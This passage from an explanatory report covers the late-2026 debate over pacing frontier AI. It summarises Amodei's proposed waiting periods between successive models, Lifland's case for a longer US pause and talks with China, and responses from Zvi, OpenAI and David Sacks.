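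On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed putting some of this into law. He still called a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he wanted the government to be able to block dangerous training and releases, and to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. In Perrow's terms, a waiting period loosens the coupling between one model and the next, because it gives people time to find a model's faults before it helps build its successor. Lifland, who favours an even longer wait than Amodei proposed, estimates that Amodei's would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

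Lifland and Amodei disagree most about how much time is needed. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, so he wants the United States to pause now and negotiate with China. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A slowdown of a year or two by American companies alone could use up that lead. He therefore also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains. Those restrictions might lengthen the lead but could make an agreement harder to reach.

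In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every country. Amodei promises to stop if AI can't be built safely, but Zvi notes that he doesn't explain how Anthropic would find that out.

OpenAI responded on the same day as Amodei's second essay, proposing instead shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. This objection is reasonable against requiring audits and evaluators for every small model, but much weaker against a waiting period for only the most capable models.

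Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported on 2 December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, that there were still no new laws or real enforcement. The United States and China had agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but neither had agreed to slow down.
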